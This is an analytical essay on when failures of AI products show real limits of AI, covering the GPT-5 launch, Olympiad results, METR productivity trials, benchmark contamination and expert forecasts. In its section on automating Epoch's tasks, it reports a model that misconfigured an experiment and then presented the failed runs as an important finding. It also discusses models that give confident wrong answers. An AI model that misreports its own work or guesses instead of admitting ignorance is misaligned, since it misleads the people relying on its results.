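The error comes from how a language model receives text. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, so "strawberry" may reach the model as three numbers that stand for "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers don't show how many r's each piece contains. The model has to learn spelling indirectly, from text that discusses it. Chatbots of that time also usually answered without spelling the word out first.

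On July 25, 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. The public could not use either system. Chatbots' mistakes in counting letters were therefore weak evidence of how well AI could do mathematics. They were better evidence that being able to do one task does not guarantee being able to do an easier one, which people who relied on chatbots needed to know.

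Users could get around the miscounting by asking the chatbot to write the letters on separate lines. Anthropic soon built this workaround into Claude by adding an instruction to number each letter when counting. OpenAI changed the model itself. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering and could spell out "strawberry" as it did so. The project's codename had been Strawberry, and one of the launch videos showed the model counting the r's. But the improvement only helped when a model reasoned before answering. In August 2025 people found that GPT-5 sometimes counted three b's in "blueberry" when it answered quickly.

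### GPT-5

By then "blueberry" was one of many complaints. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4, and Altman had encouraged people to expect a leap. In July he said he had felt useless when GPT-5 answered a question he could not. The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the giant weapon from *Star Wars*, and at the launch he compared GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD in any subject.

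The GPT-5 launch went badly. In one chart, OpenAI drew the bar for a score of 52.8 percent taller than the bar for 69.1 percent. Because of the router failure that day, some users unknowingly judged GPT-5 by its weaker model. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, and many users missed the friendlier tone of GPT-4o.

OpenAI patched these problems within days, without needing a new model. It repaired the router, made it easier to see which model was answering and gave paying users GPT-4o back.

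The larger complaint was that progress had stalled. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and argued that making language models bigger would not lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this.

How much GPT-5 improved on earlier models depended on which one people compared it with. METR estimated its time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. A subscriber who had been using o3 saw a modest improvement. But GPT-4, released 29 months before GPT-5, had an estimated time horizon of about five minutes. The time horizon had doubled about 4.8 times since then, or about once every six months, which was slightly faster than METR's estimate of the long-term trend. OpenAI had spread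 the improvement people expected from GPT-5 over several releases.

Some of the progress was also hidden because it went into making models cheaper to run. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. With 700 million weekly users, OpenAI had good reason to build a model it could afford to run for them, even if a more expensive one would have been more impressive.

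Less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI reported that a stronger, experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded them for OpenAI. A Google DeepMind model got the same score from the contest's own graders. MathArena, a project that tests AI on new mathematics problems, gave the same six problems to models the public could use. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, six short of a bronze medal.

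| System at the 2025 Olympiad | Available in July 2025? | Points out of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's experimental model | No | 35 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | No | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 13 |

Part of the gap may reflect how much computing power each system used, which neither company disclosed. Six problems are also a small sample, and training by trial and error works unusually well in mathematics. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with a general stall in AI progress. It was public before GPT-5 came out, but nobody could try the model that earned the medal, and its success made less of an impression than a chatbot's mistakes in counting letters.

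Anyone willing to pay had only a short wait for a release. On August 1, 2025, Google gave subscribers to its $250-a-month plan a faster version of Deep Think, though in Google's own tests it reached only bronze level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached gold level on the same problems, which had been public for four months by then.

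Evidence since then has gone against the broad claim that AI had stopped improving. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen sharply, and unreleased models have proved famous conjectures. Narrower criticisms have held up better. Newport was right that in 2024 and 2025 companies were getting less from simply making models larger and had turned to other kinds of training. Language models also still make confident errors, as Marcus complained.

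Karpathy made a more specific criticism in October 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that agents were unreliable, that "the models are not there" and that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can, was about ten years away. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that one executive said the interview ought to burst the AI bubble, though Karpathy himself described ten years as optimistic. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but by his own account his description of agents was out of date a few months later. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since.

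### Early 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, coding agents convinced their users that AI was advancing quickly, which GPT-5's launch had not done. Programmers who had used AI to complete a few lines at a time found that agents such as Claude Code and Codex could now build a whole program from a description. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models for this work on February 5, 2026. People who used free chatbots for recipes and travel plans saw little of this progress, and those who talked to ChatGPT aloud were still getting a model from 2024.

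A few days later Matt Shumer, an investor who had run an AI start-up, published the essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which tens of millions of people saw on the social network X. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people understood what Covid would do. He described telling an AI what app he wanted and getting back tens of thousands of lines of code that the AI had tested itself. He expected the same to happen to any job done on a computer, and thought that AI able to write such code could begin to improve itself. He argued that people who disagreed were often judging AI by free versions more than a year behind the paid ones.

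In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco reports that Emily DeJeu, who teaches business communication at Carnegie Mellon University, said it would be "misguided" to judge AI by free services alone. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared the free versions to an inexperienced intern and the paid versions to a seasoned one. But James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saw no big difference between them, because companies kept moving advanced features into their free products.

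Shumer's estimate of a lag of more than a year was too high for ordinary text chat. Free ChatGPT users could send a limited number of messages to GPT-5.2, which was two months old. The larger difference was in what the product let the model do. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, required a subscription of at least $20 a month, and someone who had only used a chat window had never watched a model work on a task for an hour.

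Critics also questioned Shumer's credibility. He had not named the app, and told CNN only that it was of "medium to high complexity" and that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex. In 2024, AI researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of a model he released, and he apologised. His history is a good reason to want details, but many programmers with no such history were describing similar experiences.

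Landay's main objection was that many other professions are not structured like programming, where a computer can run a program to see whether it works. This objection still stands, and it matches Karpathy's explanation of why AI has improved faster at programming than at giving advice. Landay also said that AI models were not writing themselves. OpenAI had just reported that its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find faults in the model's own training, so AI was helping to build its successors, but people were still directing the work.

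Marcus objected to Shumer's reliance on METR's time horizon because employers would rarely accept a 50 percent success rate. In 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including data visualisations and video games. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. Those agents predate the models that impressed Shumer, but the projects resembled paid work more closely than most benchmarks did.

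Sceptics also cited a METR experiment from early 2025, in which sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools were a year old when Shumer wrote, so the slowdown may no longer have applied. The misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because the case for rapid progress in early 2026 rested largely on programmers' own accounts, and a programmer can see that an agent has finished a job without knowing how long it would have taken otherwise.

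METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported signs that AI now made programmers faster, but it could not measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do the tasks without AI.

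## When does a product's failure show a real limit of AI?

In the early 2026 argument about AI, Shumer described an app that an AI had written and tested by itself, and his critics pointed to agents that botched freelance jobs. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because if any AI system can do a task, the research frontier is at least that good. When a product fails, a stronger system may still succeed, or the same model might succeed with more time or better tools. A failure shows a limit of AI as a whole only if the product ran the best system under good conditions, which everyday products seldom do.

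However, a model that guessed the right answer, or saw it during training, has not shown that it can do the task.

### One failure in numbers

An invented example shows how little one failure may reveal. Suppose someone wants to know whether the best AI systems can sort out a year of messy household accounts, and thinks the chances are even. They try it on a free chatbot, which fails. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

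new odds = old odds × (chance of this failure if the best systems can do the task ÷ chance of this failure if they cannot)

Suppose the free chatbot would fail 80 percent of the time if the best systems can do the task, and 95 percent of the time if they cannot. (Even then it might occasionally seem to succeed, by luck or because the user misses a mistake.) If the user starts at even odds that the best systems can do the task, a failure lowers those odds from 1 to 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the probability from 50 to 46 percent. The user has learned almost nothing, because the chatbot would probably have failed either way.

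If the user instead tries the best model at full effort, the model might fail 10 percent of the time when the task is within reach and 95 percent of the time when it is not. One failure then lowers the probability that the task is within reach to roughly 10 percent.

| System tried | Before | After one failure | After one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak free product | 50% | 46% | 80% |
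| Best model, full effort | 50% | 10% | 95% |

With these numbers, a success by the free chatbot changes the user's estimate by 30 points and a failure changes it by only 4.

Ten people who see the same free chatbot fail are mostly repeating one experiment, so their failures don't lower the probability to about 15 percent, as ten independent failures would. Users posted many miscounts of the letters in "strawberry", for example, but the mistakes had largely the same cause, so the thousandth added almost no evidence to the first.

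An AI model can appear to fail because the test contains errors. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. The corrections raised models' scores, so some of their apparent failures had been due to errors in the benchmark.

### Programmers who felt faster

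*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. The result is good evidence of a limit because the trial gave strong models to skilled people doing their own work. The programmers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and a typical project contained more than a million lines of code. They listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random which jobs they could use AI for.

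The order of these steps matters. AI can make programmers look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Here the programmers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI, so METR could simply compare the times:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

METR also adjusted for the difficulty of the jobs, because the ones where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. The confidence interval for the 19 percent slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so a slowdown was likely, but its size was very uncertain.

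The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI helped least with the work they knew best. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why the code did something in an odd way.

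Most of the programmers in the trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of the time. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real bugs from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on each fix. Becker and colleagues had early evidence of how both results could be true. Agents running the same model could often write the core of a correct solution for the projects in the trial, but they left out documentation or tests that the projects required. Such a solution passes a benchmark that only runs tests, but a programmer still has to finish it.

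Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, since AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) wrote in August that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more reliable lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true.

The follow-up began that month with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

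The true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Others refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may partly explain this. One programmer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

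*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the same data, found savings of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context. Its overall estimate was about 20 percent, but this relied on assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

Even 25 percent is far below what people report. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, which would mean taking 67 percent less time. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The survey covered different people and later tools, so some of the difference may be real, but the first trial is a good reason not to take such estimates at face value.

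The slowdown showed a real limit of early-2025 AI on large projects the programmers knew well, though that limit may have lasted less than a year. Programmers may well go on misjudging how much time AI saves them for longer than that.

### Two-thirds of a job

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho ran a similar test by trying to hand his own tasks over to AI agents. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI published his argument that such tests should be used more because the usual benchmarks all run into the same bottlenecks.

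In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger version of this test in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article, and graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

That is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. The missing third can also be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the models' token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty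 of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to copy.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

These results are easy to overinterpret. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, models will fail most of what remains. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a narrow sample of office work.

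Paid freelance work shows a similar pattern. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the best agent had completed only 2.5 percent of projects to an acceptable standard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Part of the gain came from better supporting software rather than the models themselves. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, but by the summer of 2026 the 2.5 percent figure was badly out of date.

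Both tests judge finished work, and small errors add up over a long job. For example, a client has little use for an animation if some of its frames are wrong.

### Models that guess

Benchmarks can also hide how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. If a test counts only correct answers, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank one, so guessing can only raise a model's score. But a confident wrong answer is usually worse for a user than "I don't know".

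The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with thousands of factual questions on business, law, health and other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4 percent. If two models each answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, one with Astra's rate would give about 21 wrong answers, and one with Argon's would give one or two.

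A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model on the page, but its net score was only 46. It must have got about 22 percent wrong, which is more than two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, about 59 percent, but got only about 5 percent wrong.

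Frequent guessing is a real weakness of some of the best models, but it is not a limit of AI in general, because a fairly knowledgeable model can avoid most of it. The questions test what a model remembers, so a product that searches the web may do better.

Rankings can make this weakness hard to see. Avoiding wrong answers counts for 5 percent of the Intelligence Index, according to its published weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Argon, it would gain only about three points on the index, where it already ranked second.

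Models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A year later several models had net scores above 45, even though the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) that the best models' weaknesses were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of the ambitious projects Mollick gave Fable 5.2, but the rates of guessing suggest it is too generous to the leading models as a group.

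### Laboratory results that misled

Company demonstrations can also be bad evidence of what AI can do. On December 6, 2023, Google published a six-minute video in which its new Gemini model appeared to watch and comment aloud as a person drew a duck, hid a ball under a cup and played rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually given the model still images and typed requests, as it told Bloomberg the next day.

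The requests also contained more help than viewers saw. In the video, Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from three hand gestures. In the version Google described to developers, the model got pictures of the three gestures together and a hint that it was a game. Google had noted under the video that it had shortened the pauses and answers, but it did not tell viewers there that Gemini had never held the conversation.

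The video was misleading about what AI could do in December 2023 but fairly accurate about what came next. In May 2024 OpenAI and Google demonstrated assistants that could talk about live video, and a year later Google was offering the feature free on phones. Anyone who concluded from the staging that the whole idea was fake would have been wrong within months.

At the same launch, Google also advertised that Gemini Ultra, its largest model, had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4. The comparison favored Gemini, which had reasoned through each question up to 32 times and used the most common answer when enough attempts agreed, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler method. With that method, Gemini scored 83.7 percent. Google's technical report gave both of Gemini's scores, but its advertising used the higher one.

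Special setups still make a large difference to how well a model performs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to Fortune (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark confirmed that the model achieved that score with a particularly powerful harness, the software and tools through which a model acts. With the standard harness, Astra scored 63 percent.

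The higher score is evidence about the frontier, because one success is enough to show that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to what a customer will get from the same model in a different product. Even the 63 percent score was well above that of any other public model at the time.

Leaked questions are a more serious problem, because a model that has memorized an answer may be unable to solve a similar question. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written training and test data, added new, private tasks to GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Every model Mercor lists did worse on the extended version.

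| Model | Original tasks | Extended version | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last place to first on the new tasks. Those tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the change in ranking. Some of the other models may have had training that suited the public tasks unusually well. Mercor sells this kind of data, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks.

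Public questions don't always inflate scores. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of its factual test, the models averaged only 0.2 points higher on the private part. The firm still gave more weight to private questions in September 2026 "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in October they rose to 60 percent of its index. The new version includes a coding test that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, the standard that METR's programmers had to meet.

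Outsiders often can't tell whether a benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

### Invention, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed case for judging AI by real use. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods and models, developing products, and adoption. A laboratory can improve a model in months. A useful product takes longer because someone has to make it reliable and fit it to a particular job. Adoption is slowest because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their rules and how they divide up work.

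"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power. On this view, AI affects the economy when people put it to productive use, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to when that will happen. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

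One of their examples is a program from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. As with Watson in medicine, hospital use revealed a fault that earlier tests had not.

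Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that counts of users exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has since grown a great deal. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed to data showing that near-daily use had more than doubled, though a person can use AI every day and ask it only a few simple questions.

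Their argument is strong for wages, productivity and most jobs, where an ability that nobody uses has no effect, but weaker where a few users can have a large effect. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in major operating systems when only Anthropic's staff and a few partners could use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. An attacker who downloads such a model does not need anyone else to adopt AI.

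Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools, and that being able to cause harm is not the same as causing it. An Epoch AI analysis that Stewart linked to in October gives this some support. According to its title, cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. But that covers only about four months, and Fable 5 passed most hacking questions to a weaker model, so its release was a limited test of what unrestricted access would do.

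AI research is another exception. An AI company can adopt its own model within days, without waiting for customers or regulators, and use it to build the next one. If this makes research much faster, the frontier can move a long way before most offices adopt AI. METR's evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic suggests that this speedup has begun.

AI is not yet doing the research alone, though. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best method achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. A model can still save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments without having good ideas of its own. The test also covered only one invention in one field,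 and stronger internal models might have done better.

### What to ask about a reported failure

Whether a product's failure shows a real limit of AI depends partly on which model the product uses, because some failures carry over to stronger systems and others do not. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most household purposes, but recommended it for long or difficult work. So if Opus 5.5 gives bad advice about a stained carpet, Fable 5.2 may well do the same, but if Opus 5.5 stops halfway through a large program, that is only weak evidence that Fable 5.2 would too.

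The same product name can also cover very different conditions, so a report that says only "I asked ChatGPT" leaves out the tier, reasoning time and tools, which all matter. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed by 37 points because of the harness.

It also helps to know how many attempts there were and who chose which one to show. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time and 10,000 people ask that question, about 500 of them will have a wrong answer to post. But if a model succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, it will fail five times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Five careful attempts by one person can therefore reveal more than hundreds of screenshots shared because they were funny.

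The last step is to check whether the best system still fails, usually by trying the task again. The Remote Labor Index figure rose more than sixfold between its launch and Fable 5, and the slowdown METR found in early 2025 had probably disappeared a year later. The strongest public models still failed Epoch AI's tasks in November 2026, but nobody outside the AI companies can run the same check on an unreleased model.

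## How well did experts judge the pace of progress?

If products hide progress, AI researchers should have forecast it better than people who judged AI by its products, because researchers see new results earlier. Decades of surveys and several contests with checkable questions offer a rough test of this.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people attending lectures at University College London. Most thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right, since it had not arrived by 2022.

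More recent surveys have asked researchers to name the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and reported the answers in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Grace and colleagues set a higher bar in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 21 percent replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from late 2019, and Grace and colleagues repeated theirs in 2022 and 2023.

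| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170, including 29 of the most cited AI authors | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 conference authors | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 |

Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the forecast date moved by only one year, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. Among people who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough for this to be chance. In little more than a year after the summer of 2022, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier.

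Perhaps researchers, like everyone else, needed a product to show them how far AI had come. But GPT-4 was also a large research advance, and the 2023 survey covered more conferences and mostly different people. The respondents' other answers also cast doubt on the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and those dates moved by only about one year on average. In 2023 they also asked when machines could take over every occupation, rather than every task. That change of wording moved the date 69 years later, to 2116, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

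Forecasts about specific tasks are easier to check. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match people at translation by 2024, which was about right. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. They were most wrong about mathematics, where they expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university contest. In November 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper.

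Non-experts have sometimes expected faster progress than experts. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked both groups when they expected human-level AI. The non-experts' median answer was 2039, decades earlier than the experts'. Most non-experts knew AI through the products of the time and the news, which in 2017 gave heavy coverage to AlphaGo and promises of driverless cars. If the products obscured progress, they didn't make non-experts pessimistic about it.

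### Predictions with a deadline

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest with much shorter deadlines. He recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered a $5,000 prize pool for each question. He asked them to predict the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The best system at the time scored 6.9 percent on one of these benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions.

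Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that forecasters had expected a score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but the actual result was 50.3 percent. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they expected 57 percent and the best model reached 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of their predictions. The forecasters slightly underestimated progress at recognising actions in videos, but overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the model.

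Google published the 50.3 percent result on June 30, the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the forecasters would have looked much better. They had to predict when a company would publish a result as well as when it would achieve one, and people inside Google presumably knew the score earlier.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. When his group created the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected a score of just over 50 percent by June 2025. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8 percent, according to Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

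Researchers did better once they had to write their predictions down. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for the following June. Both results fell comfortably within his expected range, with MATH a little below his median and MMLU a little above it. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that AI experts in another contest had also done better than the generalists. He thought making formal forecasts had helped, since his earlier low opinion of researchers' predictions came from hallway conversations.

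A reader who had taken part in both contests commented under that article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A public forecast can therefore lack the people who know most about the frontier, since those who have seen an unreleased model often have a duty to keep quiet about it.

### An Olympiad gold at 2.3 percent

The other contest was a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI or climate, or superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. Nearly all the forecasting took place before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with the first 38 outcomes, four of which concern AI benchmarks and contests.

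| What AI achieved | Chance given by AI experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent from the superforecasters. Multiplying each group's chances together favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence for them is much weaker than that ratio suggests, because it treats the questions as independent when better language models drove all four results.

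Experts in the tournament tended to expect faster progress in their own field, which may also have helped the AI experts' forecasts. In climate technology, this tendency made experts less accurate. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. So the AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly.

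A simple rule that extended the current trend was at least as accurate as the typical participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but there was no evidence that it beat the simple rule.

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts. In the early rounds, the experts expected faster progress than the public did, the reverse of what Walsh found in 2017, but slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave about a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. A 60 percent chance spread over 15 years leaves only a small chance of success in the first year, though a single early success doesn't prove the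 forecast wrong.

In a later round, published in February 2026, superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views.

### Scores, money and use

Benchmark forecasts became more accurate for a while. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

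| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on mathematics, but they expected too much progress in fixing bugs and too little in security. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and they predicted the scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. So a person can predict next year's scores well without knowing what they will lead to.

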